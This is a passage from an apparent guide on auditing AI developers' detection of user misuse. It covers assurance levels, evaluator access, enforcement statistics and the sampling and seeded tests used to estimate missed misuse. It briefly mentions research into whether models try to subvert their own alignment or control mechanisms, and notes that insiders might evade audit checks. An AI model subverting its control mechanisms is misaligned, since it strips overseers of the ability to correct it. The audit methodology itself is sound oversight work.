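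An assessor often learns more by comparing two pieces of evidence than by studying either one. Suppose a rota lists four reviewers for an eight-hour night shift, and the system log shows that they closed 2,880 flags. That is 720 flags each, or 40 seconds per flag. If the written procedure requires reviewers to read the whole conversation and the account's recent history, they can't have been following it.

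### "Not shown" and "absent"

Stage 0 covers two findings, and the report should always state which one applies. "Absent" means the assessor has good evidence that an arrangement doesn't exist. For example, the reviewers and their manager all say there is no written rule for calling the police, and a search of the company's policies finds none. "Not shown" means the assessor can't tell whether it exists. This label can also be used at higher stages. A developer that shows the assessor a good procedure but refuses to open its case files is at stage 2, with stage 3 not shown.

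A developer has to write a rule if it has none, but only has to disclose one it withheld. If auditors report that a rule doesn't exist when the developer only refused to show it, the developer can publish the rule the next day and cast doubt on the rest of the report.

Both findings still receive the same score, because otherwise a developer with no rule would score better by refusing access than by admitting it has none. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite two standards for financial auditors as precedents. The report should therefore also explain why the evidence is missing. The developer may have refused access, a law may have prevented disclosure, or staff may have deleted the records under a normal retention rule. If the assessor ran out of time, it is fairer to leave the requirement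 unrated.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Evidence grades apply to single ratings, while the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 apply to a whole audit. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and takes less on trust. The costs below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust |
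|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through a programming interface, with safety classifiers on or off; an overview of safeguards; some internal information; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says, including that practice matches the documents |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's internal workings; full safety documentation; decision records; information on past incidents; interviews across several departments | That the parts not sampled resemble those sampled, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
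| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Complete access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; continuous access to internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, and several independent audit teams | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the people who designed the checks |

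They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

At level 1 an auditor can write fraud conversations and send them to the model. However, an outside user sees only whether the model answers. A flag that goes silently to a reviewer is invisible from outside, so the auditor has to ask the company which conversations raised one. An honest finding might read:

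> The developer reported that 41 of our 50 fraud conversations raised a flag. It has a written procedure for reviewing flags, but we did not examine whether staff follow it.

According to Brundage and colleagues, a level 1 audit can't detect gaps between documentation and practice. Such an audit will therefore rarely support a rating above stage 2.

A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can find negligence, or favourable results that the company has cherry-picked. A finding on misuse could then be much stronger:

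> Reviewers followed the written procedure for 92 of the 93 dismissed flags we drew at random from the developer's own apps. We assume the developer's list of flags was complete.

This could support stage 3 and, with the assessor's own tests, stage 4, but only for the routes the auditor examined. The level 2 access that Brundage and colleagues describe includes information about past incidents, but their description doesn't mention users' conversations. An auditor who wants to check reviewers' decisions should make sure the contract grants access to those conversations.

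### Why levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027, depending on investment. The hardest problem at the top two levels is making the auditor confident that nothing important is missing, because an employee can disable a safety feature with a small change or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

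One proposed remedy is compute accounting, which aims to expose hidden training runs by tracking how a company uses its computing hardware. This would do little to reveal tampering with misuse records, because deleting an awkward case takes almost no computing power. Tamper-evident logs would help more, because they would show that something had been deleted. Rewards for whistleblowers, which Brundage and colleagues also propose, would help more too.

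Auditors at these levels also need to check very sensitive material without learning more than necessary. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations inside secure hardware that protects both sides' information, but only on small systems that were not in production. Auditors also cannot yet keep a finding up to date automatically. They would need tools that detect relevant changes as they happen, and the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new examination.

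### A strong programme with weak verification

A stage describes the developer's arrangements, and an assurance level describes the audit. Suppose developer A runs an excellent misuse team but gives its auditor only three weeks, a set of policies and two interviews. The auditor can award stage 2 but must record stages 3 and 4 as not shown. Developer B has a chaotic team but gives several auditors unrestricted access for two years, and they award stage 1 with great confidence. Someone who sees only the stages will conclude that A is slightly better than B, when A may be far better. The report should print the assurance level beside the profile of five stages and shouldn't combine the two into one number, because an average would let good access offset bad detection.

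Auditors given more access may still reach an unfavourable conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about model use, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Their judgement was a criticism of Anthropic's argument, not a finding that the risk was high. Assessors of misuse detection should likewise distinguish a claim that lacks support from one that is false.

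### User privacy and legal privilege

To find wrongly dismissed flags, an assessor has to read conversations in which reviewers found no misuse. Most of those users did nothing wrong, and some will have written about their health, debts or marriage. They may not expect anyone outside the company to read this, so a developer that plans to be audited should say in its privacy policy that outside assessors may read conversations. The assessor should read no more than the test requires. For example, when a developer flags apparent child sexual abuse material, the date of the flag and the receipt from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children are enough to show whether the developer reported it promptly, so the assessor doesn't need to open the file.

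Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, causes more trouble for outside reporting. Lawyers often decide whether an incident meets a legal definition, and in US law a company that shows their advice to an outsider may lose the right to withhold it in a lawsuit. If the only record of a reporting decision is a lawyer's memo, the assessor can't see how the company decided.

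The developer can avoid this by recording the facts, criterion and decision in the case register as usual and putting the lawyers' reasoning in a separate memo that the assessor doesn't see. The assessor can then compare the facts with the criterion independently, but won't learn whether the company ignored its lawyers' advice. If a developer labels the whole register as privileged, the assessor should rate every requirement that depends on it "not shown".

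### Four ways to examine sensitive records

Auditors lose the least confidence in the evidence when they read the original files at the developer's office. They use a company computer, take notes and remove no copies. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" read a rival's secrets in controlled rooms and take no part in decisions that the information could influence. The main drawback is that another auditor can't repeat the work later unless the developer preserves the sample. Developers also need assurance that notes won't leak. METR (2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality it uses to protect information, from public to siloed within the organisation.

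Redacted files are more convenient because the assessor can study them elsewhere. But redaction can remove the fact that determined a decision. If a threat is credible only when it has an identifiable target, the assessor can't judge it with the name blacked out. Replacing the name with a label such as "user's former manager" would protect the person and still show that the target was identifiable. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that incident records cover the actors involved, the causes and the responses, and a redacted file should leave all of these understandable. The assessor should compare a random sample of files, chosen after redaction, with the originals. Otherwise, the developer has in effect edited the evidence unchecked, and the files are good enough only for stage 2.

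The assessor may not need to read any conversations to check requirements that involve counting. The assessor can write a database query and watch one of the developer's employees run it. This suits the stage 3 requirement that classifiers score 99 per cent of requests. But the assessor can't tell whether the database is complete or whether the employee is searching an edited copy. Comparing the total with billing records would expose a large gap, and searching for test conversations that the assessor sent earlier would expose some smaller ones. The developer can also see from the query what the assessor is looking for, so the assessor should ask for it without notice.

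With automated summaries, an AI model reads each conversation and describes it without personal details. This lets an assessor cover thousands of conversations, but it gives the least confidence in the findings. The model may omit a crucial sentence, and if the developer uses similar models for flagging and summarising, both may miss the same fraud. The model might well have summarised the dating-app conversations described earlier as "romantic role-play". Summaries are useful for deciding which conversations to read, but they shouldn't support a stage 3 rating for investigation unless the assessor has compared a random sample with the originals and found very few serious omissions.

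A research pilot at Anthropic indicates how many conversations auditors could study without access to transcripts. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and never received the raw text. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so an audit on the same terms would have no evidence about misuse through those services.

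### Access that outsiders obtained in 2026

Early in 2026, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Companies have more reason to share information under this arrangement, but readers of the public report can't judge what the companies held back.

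METR gained much deeper access to Anthropic in October. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the withheld text. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

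Press accounts differ on METR's access to customer data and legally privileged information. Reuters reports that both are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe them as areas that Anthropic can redact from publications. If METR may read users' conversations but not publish them, it could check reviewers' decisions. If it may not read them, it could not support stage 3 for investigation, even if its staff worked alongside the misuse team for a year.

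OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assignment, they may see source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation and talk to the staff responsible. The assignments ITPro describes concern how models behave, and none covers how OpenAI handles users who misuse them. For example, Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms.

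Critics objected to the limits on this access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who hasn't been approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible but thinks their access falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged.

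A list of approved interviewees would seriously limit an audit of misuse detection, because a reviewer who knows that her team closes flags unread is unlikely to be on it. Even without a list, staff may be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two employees says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Auditors should pick interviewees at random from the rota, meet them in private, and get the developer's written promise beforehand that answering questions won't count as a breach of confidentiality.

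Every assessor should ask for the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo Research secured this right, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Without it, an assessor could record a requirement as "not shown" but couldn't tell readers that the developer had refused to open the files.

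## What can be rated from public information alone

Even a developer that refuses all access will usually have published something about misuse, and an assessor should read it before asking for anything else. This desk review takes little effort, and it lets the assessor give each area of the scale a provisional stage and list questions for the developer. The stages will mostly be low, because a document can support stage 2 at most.

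### What developers publish

| Publication | What an assessor can learn from it | Highest stage it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Which uses the developer forbids | None, but it supplies criteria |
| Threat reports | How staff found, investigated and stopped particular cases | 1 for detection, investigation and learning from cases; 1 for outside reporting if the report says whom staff told |
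| Counts of bans and appeals | How much enforcement the developer claims | None |
| Counts of child-safety reports | How many reports the developer says it sent | 1 for outside reporting, if the recipient's figures agree |
| Transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content online | How the developer finds and acts on such content in the features the law covers | 1 for detection |
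| Safety and compliance frameworks | Who handles serious incidents, and by what deadlines | 2 for outside reporting, if the framework covers every type of recipient and other evidence supports stage 1 |

A ban count doesn't support any stage because it is the developer's own statement about records that outsiders haven't seen. Child-safety reports are easier to check because the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives them and publishes yearly totals for each company. An assessor can compare those totals with the developer's figures.

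Threat reports contain the most detail. For each case, the assessor can note who first noticed the misuse, when staff acted, whom they told and what they changed afterwards. The dates matter because stage 1 for detection requires action in the past 90 days, and a report published in September may describe a ban from May. Developers choose which cases to publish. If eight of ten published cases began with a tip from another company, the developer's own detection might be weak, or the developer might have preferred cases that showed off its partnerships.

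The EU reports follow a common template, which should make companies easier to compare, but they cover only part of a developer's traffic. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and the company says the template doesn't always suit such a service. The overview describes classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, a check of uploaded images against known abuse images, and a way for users to report content. It doesn't meet the core requirement for stage 2 because it doesn't list the traffic that Anthropic leaves unchecked.

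From public information alone, a developer that publishes detailed threat reports might get stage 1 in every area except case records, where it would get stage 0, marked "not shown", because outsiders never see the case register. Developers with excellent and mediocre misuse teams could easily get the same profile, so the questions from a desk review are often more useful than the ratings.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

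Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed enforcement figures of any developer. For January to June 2025, it reported 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals (Anthropic, 2025). For the next six months, it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals (Anthropic, 2026). Reported bans rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to an update published in July (Anthropic, 2026). An archived page extends the series back to 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

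| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

Neither of the last two columns is a good estimate of the share of Anthropic's bans that fall on people who have done nothing wrong. For the second half of 2025, the two figures are 3.3 per cent and 0.12 per cent.

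The 3.3 per cent figure covers only users who appealed, who aren't a random sample of banned users. Innocent users have more reason to appeal, which would make the figure too high for bans in general. But guilty users can easily appeal too, and reviewers may wrongly reject some honest appeals, both of which push the figure down. If the same rate applied to all 1.45 million bans, about 47,000 would be wrongful.

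The 0.12 per cent figure leaves out any wrongful ban that Anthropic did not reverse. A wrongly banned user may open another account, switch to a rival or never find the appeal form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says the form is available only to users who log in with the banned account. Developers may also restore accounts without an appeal. A reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, mentions a mass suspension in July 2026 that the company resolved with a general fix. A forum thread is weak evidence, but an assessor should ask whether a developer's reversal count includes such corrections.

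If every reversal corrected a wrongful ban, the true number would be:

> wrongful bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic does not publish what share of wrongly banned users appeal or what share of those appeals succeed. If 60 per cent appealed and 90 per cent of them succeeded, the 1,700 reversals would imply about 3,100 wrongful bans, or 0.2 per cent of all bans. If only 5 per cent appealed and half of them succeeded, the reversals would imply 68,000 wrongful bans, or 4.7 per cent. An assessor with access could estimate the actual rate by re-deciding 1,000 randomly chosen bans, which should turn up about two wrongful ones in the first case and 47 in the second.

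In the 2026 figures, bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at about the same rate, but reversals rose about 25-fold. A new detector may have banned many innocent users, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. A single faulty batch of bans could also have produced most of the reversals. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise or break bans down by type of violation.

Readers also cannot conclude that misuse rose eightfold. In August 2025, Anthropic said that it acted against users who broke its usage policy. By January 2026, its description also covered breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The company may only have been describing an old practice more fully, but the ban total can include people whose only violation was living in an unsupported country. The total also counts accounts rather than people, so one fraud group with 5,000 accounts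 adds 5,000 to it. The assessor should ask for bans broken down by reason, detection method and linked group.

### OpenAI's child-safety reports

OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to WIRED's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). In the first half of 2025, it sent 75,027. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The number grew 79-fold in the first year and by another 69 per cent in the second.

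Part of the first increase comes from a drop in the amount of content per report. The 947 reports in 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content, or 3.4 each, while the 75,027 reports in 2025 covered 74,559, or about one each. OpenAI may have begun to file items separately, or to send more reports without an image or video attached. The number of pieces of content still rose 23-fold.

Neither number is a count of offenders or distinct images. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or item, that it counts an item again when it appears in another account, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases.

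Several things could have caused the rest of the rise:

- More people used ChatGPT, and more of OpenAI's products let them upload images. WIRED mentions both. The video app Sora came out in September 2025, too late for that year's figure but in time to affect the next one.
- A larger share of users tried to make or share abusive material. NCMEC's data fit this explanation, since reports involving generative AI rose by 1,325 per cent across all companies between 2023 and 2024, but the other explanations could have produced that rise too.
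- OpenAI got better at finding such material, or hired more people to review it.
- The law changed. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the 2024 extension of the reporting duty contributed to a rise of 158 per cent in enticement reports and 323 per cent in trafficking reports from all sources in 2025.

A total doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The second would mean that OpenAI's service has become more dangerous, and the third that it has become safer. Dividing reports by the number of uploaded images would remove much of the effect of growth, and a breakdown by detection method would help test the third explanation.

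Anthropic has started to publish such a breakdown. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an image with those of known abuse images. A classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. So the new classifier can't explain most of the reports, and the wider legal duty probably added few, at least for Anthropic. These figures are harder to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic previously counted pieces of content rather than reports, with 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second.

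Counts of flags would be even less reliable than counts of reports. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's claim that a new classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48 per cent while finding about as many abusive ones. A developer that adopted such a classifier and published only its flag counts would appear to have nearly halved its problem, even though it was finding about as many abusive images as before.

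OpenAI's page also counts government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Authorities sent these requests to OpenAI, so an assessor shouldn't mistake them for referrals.

### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders comparing developers may prefer to start with a published rating, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded in full. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F on whole domains rather than single indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to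 get an overall score.

One of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain covers reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. It includes large-scale misuse, near misses and dangerous behaviour by models. The table shows the institute's findings beside each company's grade for the whole domain.

| Company | Notifying governments | Public accounts of misuse | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
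| Anthropic | A framework that covers identifying serious incidents, alerting an incident commander and reporting by legal deadlines | Regular threat reports; enforcement counts | B+ |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body, according to its survey answer | Nine reports from February 2024 to February 2026 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public | One report, from January 2025 | B- |
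| Meta | Will give authorities summaries of risk from internal use of its models, "as appropriate" | Would update a preparedness report after a major incident | D+ |
| Z.ai | Only a summary of Chinese law | None listed | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Only a summary of Chinese law | None listed | D |
| xAI | No information found | A general aim of "public transparency" | D |
| DeepSeek | Only a summary of Chinese law | None listed | D- |
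| Mistral | No information found | No information found | D- |

OpenAI's survey answer is the most surprising entry, because the reporting duty in California's SB 53 applies to the company regardless of its own policy, and the company has publicly promised to tell the police about imminent threats to others. The answer may concern only voluntary notices to governments, so an assessor should ask what it covers and whether staff have a written procedure for complying with the law.

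The entries for the three Chinese companies describe a law rather than anything the companies did. The law is broader than the American and European rules discussed earlier because it requires providers to report both unlawful AI-generated content and users' misuse to the authorities. Z.ai also ticked every item in a survey question on emergency response, including a full live drill in the past year and a 24-hour line to government agencies. These are only statements, so Z.ai gets no stage for them until it produces a document, such as the record of the drill.

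In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute found no incident-reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's framework dates from February 2026 and refers to the Californian and EU laws, which suggests that legal duties did more than ratings to make it public.

The domain grades alone show none of this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B-, although one reported no notification policy and the other had at least a conditional commitment. The same domain also covers whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it answered the institute's survey, and how it lobbies on AI laws. If a panellist weighted the ten indicators equally, moving a company from F to A+ on incident reporting would add 0.43 points to its domain score, slightly more than the step from B- to B, and about 0.07 to its overall score. Differences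 that small shouldn't count for much. The Index itself gives OpenAI a C in its table of overall grades and a C+ in the text, for the same score of 2.28.

The Index has no indicator specifically for how well a company detects misuse by its users. An assessor should use the evidence sheets in its appendix as a guide to the original documents and ignore the grades.

### A rating by the recipient

Most other outside ratings also depend on what companies disclose. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is designed to measure transparency. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its own rating of frameworks. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two ratings about a company's framework is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

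NCMEC's assessment is narrower but doesn't depend on disclosure, because it judges the reports it receives. In its report on 2025, it named twelve companies that had each sent at least 100 reports and had left out the information needed to work out where the offence took place in more than half of them. Without a location, NCMEC can't pass a report to a particular police force. The list includes Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. NCMEC said Amazon's and xAI's reports improved considerably in early 2026.

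Rating AI companies by the number of reports they file can be misleading, since it would have made Amazon look like the most diligent in the country in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) states that 1.1 million of that year's 1.5 million AI-related reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information. Amazon's reports concerned suspected abuse images in training data rather than users.

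For xAI, NCMEC's list is also more informative than the Index, which had no information on how the company notifies governments. The list showed that xAI was sending reports and that most of them were hard to use. But NCMEC's evidence covers only child exploitation, and it can't reveal cases that a company never found. No comparable body receives and assesses developers' reports of fraud or planned violence.

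### Does rating disclosure reward the wrong thing?

Critics can argue that public ratings reward good writing. A company with a skilled policy team can publish a framework, sign commitments and answer surveys while its reviewers close misuse flags without reading them. A company that does good work but publishes little gets a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute concedes much of this. It says it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. In its findings, it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

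Disclosure gives outsiders something to check. If Anthropic had published only its usage policy, nobody outside the company could have asked why its reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic called its first figures a starting point, and the later ones are more detailed.

This reply works only for claims specific enough to be wrong. An outsider can compare "15,079 reports to NCMEC" with NCMEC's records, but can't check "we take misuse seriously". A rating could give credit only for specific claims, and more credit once someone has checked them. It would still be a limited measure of detection, because developers can't publish a count of the misuse they missed.

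Companies that publish checkable claims also open themselves to criticism that silent companies avoid. The three categories in Anthropic's breakdown of child-safety reports add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than its stated total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. There may be an ordinary reason, such as a fourth category too small to list. The assessor should ask about the gap but shouldn't lower the rating for it, because nobody could have found it if Anthropic had published only the total.

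## Testing whether misuse is detected

With access to a developer's traffic, an assessor can estimate in six steps how much misuse the developer misses:

1. Map every product and type of misuse to a detector and an owner.
2. Mark the gaps.
3. Review a random sample of the traffic that detectors flagged.
4. Review a random sample of the traffic they didn't flag.
5. Run seeded tests that the developer has agreed to.
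6. Compare the results with cases that outsiders found first.

Making the map before testing saves work, because the assessor doesn't need to send 60 test messages about fraud if the map already shows that nothing checks the product for it.

### Mapping detectors and marking gaps

The assessor maps detection coverage in a table with a row for each type of misuse and a column for each access route. The rows come from the developer's usage policy, so that every forbidden use appears, and the columns come from billing records, which are less likely than a product list to leave out an old or obscure service. Each cell lists the detector and the person who has to act if it stops working.

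Here is part of a map for the hypothetical developer described earlier, which handles half its conversations in its own apps:

| Type of misuse | Own apps (50%) | Programming interface, ordinary logging (25%) | Programming interface, no data kept (10%) | Cloud company (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud in a single conversation | Classifier; fraud lead | Classifier; fraud lead | Classifier; no owner | Gap: nobody knows what the cloud company checks |
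| Fraud spread over several accounts | Weekly search for linked accounts; fraud lead | Gap: customers don't identify their users | Gap | Gap |
| Planned violence | Classifier and user reports; threat lead | Classifier; threat lead | Gap | Gap |
| Known child abuse images | Hash matching; child safety lead | Hash matching; child safety lead | Hash matching; child safety lead | Cloud company's hash matching; named contact there |

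In this example, nothing looks for planned violence in a quarter of the developer's conversations.

A filled cell in the map doesn't prove that the developer can detect that misuse, because every kind of detector has limits. OpenAI lists hash matching, classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among its tools. Hash matching finds only images that someone has already identified. Some developers also use probes, which look for warning patterns in a model's internal calculations as it writes an answer. Probes are fast and need little computing power, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model. The map should therefore record which model version and which languages the developer last tested each detector on. If nobody has tested a fraud classifier in Khmer, the map should show a gap for Khmer. It should also show a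 gap wherever a detector has no owner.

For each gap in monitoring, the assessor notes the share of traffic affected, the reason for the gap and the date by which the developer plans to close it. The assessor also compares the number of requests served with the number each detector scored. This kind of check would have exposed TD Bank's unmonitored transactions.

### Sampling flagged traffic

Suppose the developer handles 10 million conversations in a month and its detectors flag 20,000. The assessor draws 400 of the flagged conversations at random. Two reviewers judge each one without seeing what the developer decided, and they confirm misuse in 120, or 30 per cent. If the same share holds for all 20,000, about 6,000 flags are true and 14,000 are false alarms. With a sample of 400, the true share could plausibly be from 26 to 35 per cent, which would mean between 5,100 and 6,900 true flags.

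The assessor should report the share of correct flags for each detector, because an average can hide large differences between them. Hash matching, for example, may be right nearly every time while a new classifier is right one time in ten. Counting offenders as well as conversations is also useful, since a single fraud group might account for 2,000 of the 6,000 conversations.

### Sampling unflagged traffic

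The detection rate is the number of true flags, here 6,000, divided by all misuse, both flagged and missed. The only direct way to estimate how much was missed is to read conversations that no detector flagged.

The assessor reads 3,000 of the 9.98 million unflagged conversations, drawn at random, and finds no misuse. The unflagged conversations could still include many cases of misuse. If a share *p* of them were misuse, the chance of finding none in *n* random ones would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used for the earlier sample of 59 police referrals. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When a random sample of *n* contains no cases, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 3 in *n*.

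If no misuse is found in 3,000 conversations, the rate could therefore still be 1 in 1,000, or about 10,000 missed conversations. The detectors would then have found 6,000 of the 16,000 conversations involving misuse, or 38 per cent.

| Unflagged conversations read, with no misuse found | Missed misuse could be as high as | Detection rate could be as low as | The same, if reviewers recognise only half of the misuse they read |
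|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 38% | 23% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 86% | 75% |

These figures are limits, so the true number of missed conversations could be only 50. The audit report should say that the result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 38 per cent, not that the rate is 38 per cent. If the assessor had found one case of misuse in the 3,000, the limit on missed conversations would rise to about 16,000 and the lowest detection rate would fall to about 28 per cent.

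At two minutes per conversation, reviewing 3,000 conversations takes 100 hours and reviewing 30,000 takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's working time. The larger sample also exposes ten times as many innocent users' conversations to the assessor.

The last column of the table concerns the rule of three's assumption that a conversation is innocent if the reviewer finds it innocent. A reviewer who read only one exchange from the dating-app operation described earlier would have seen ordinary role-play. To measure how often reviewers miss misuse, the assessor can mix 100 conversations from confirmed cases into their pile without telling them. If they recognise only 50, the upper limit on missed misuse doubles.

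### Reading more of the riskier traffic

If reviewers read a simple random sample of conversations, they spend most of their time on harmless ones, such as requests for recipes or homework help. The assessor can instead put the conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold in a separate group and sample a larger share of that group than of the rest.

Suppose the detectors missed 2,000 conversations, and 1,800 of them are in a riskier group, the 200,000 conversations that scored highest below the threshold. A simple random sample of 3,000 conversations would have a 55 per cent chance of containing no misuse. If the assessor instead splits the same 3,000, reading 2,000 from the riskier group and 1,000 from the rest, the riskier sample should contain about 18 cases. Each conversation in that sample represents 100 in the group, so if it contains 18 cases, the estimate is 1,800 missed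 conversations in the group, with a range of about 1,100 to 2,800. The developer can also learn from the cases found.

Concentrating the sample on high-scoring conversations gives a weaker upper limit on the misuse missed in the rest. If the assessor reads 1,000 of the other 9.78 million conversations and finds no misuse, that group could still contain about 29,000 missed cases. The assessor should report the two groups separately and keep reading some low-scoring conversations, because the groups are based on the detectors' own scores, and a kind of fraud that the classifier doesn't recognise at all will get a low score.

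### Running seeded tests

Seeded tests avoid the rarity problem because the assessor knows exactly how much misuse was added. One or two people at the developer know about the test, but reviewers and investigators don't. Those who know hold a sealed list of the test accounts so that they can stop a report about an invented person before it reaches the police and later remove the test cases from the developer's statistics. The assessor writes new messages for each round and bases some of them on confirmed past cases. The messages need enough detail to show what the user intends, but nothing that would be dangerous if it leaked.

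For every few harmful messages, the assessor adds a harmless one on the same subject, such as a bank's warning to customers about investment scams. Otherwise a detector that flagged every mention of investments would get a perfect score.

If the assessor sends 60 fraud conversations and the detectors flag 51 (85 per cent), the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from about 74 to 92 per cent. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), uses the same method because the simpler textbook formula is unreliable for samples of this kind. Here the simpler formula would give 76 to 94 per cent, which slightly favours the developer.

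The illustrative scale requires a flag in at least 80 per cent of attempts for stage 4, so this developer passes. But the true rate could still be below 80 per cent. At the same success rate, it would take about 260 test conversations to raise the lower end of the interval above 80 per cent. The requirement applies to each type of misuse separately, and splitting the 60 conversations across six types would leave only 10 for each, too few for a precise estimate. A result of 8 out of 10 has an interval from 49 to 94 per cent.

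The 85 per cent detection rate applies to messages like the ones the assessor wrote. The rate for real fraud will differ if those messages are more blatant, or if the test accounts look unusual because they are all a day old, so the assessor still needs the random samples, which contain real misuse. These tests cover only whether misuse is flagged, and the next section covers what staff do with the flags.

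### Comparing with cases that outsiders found

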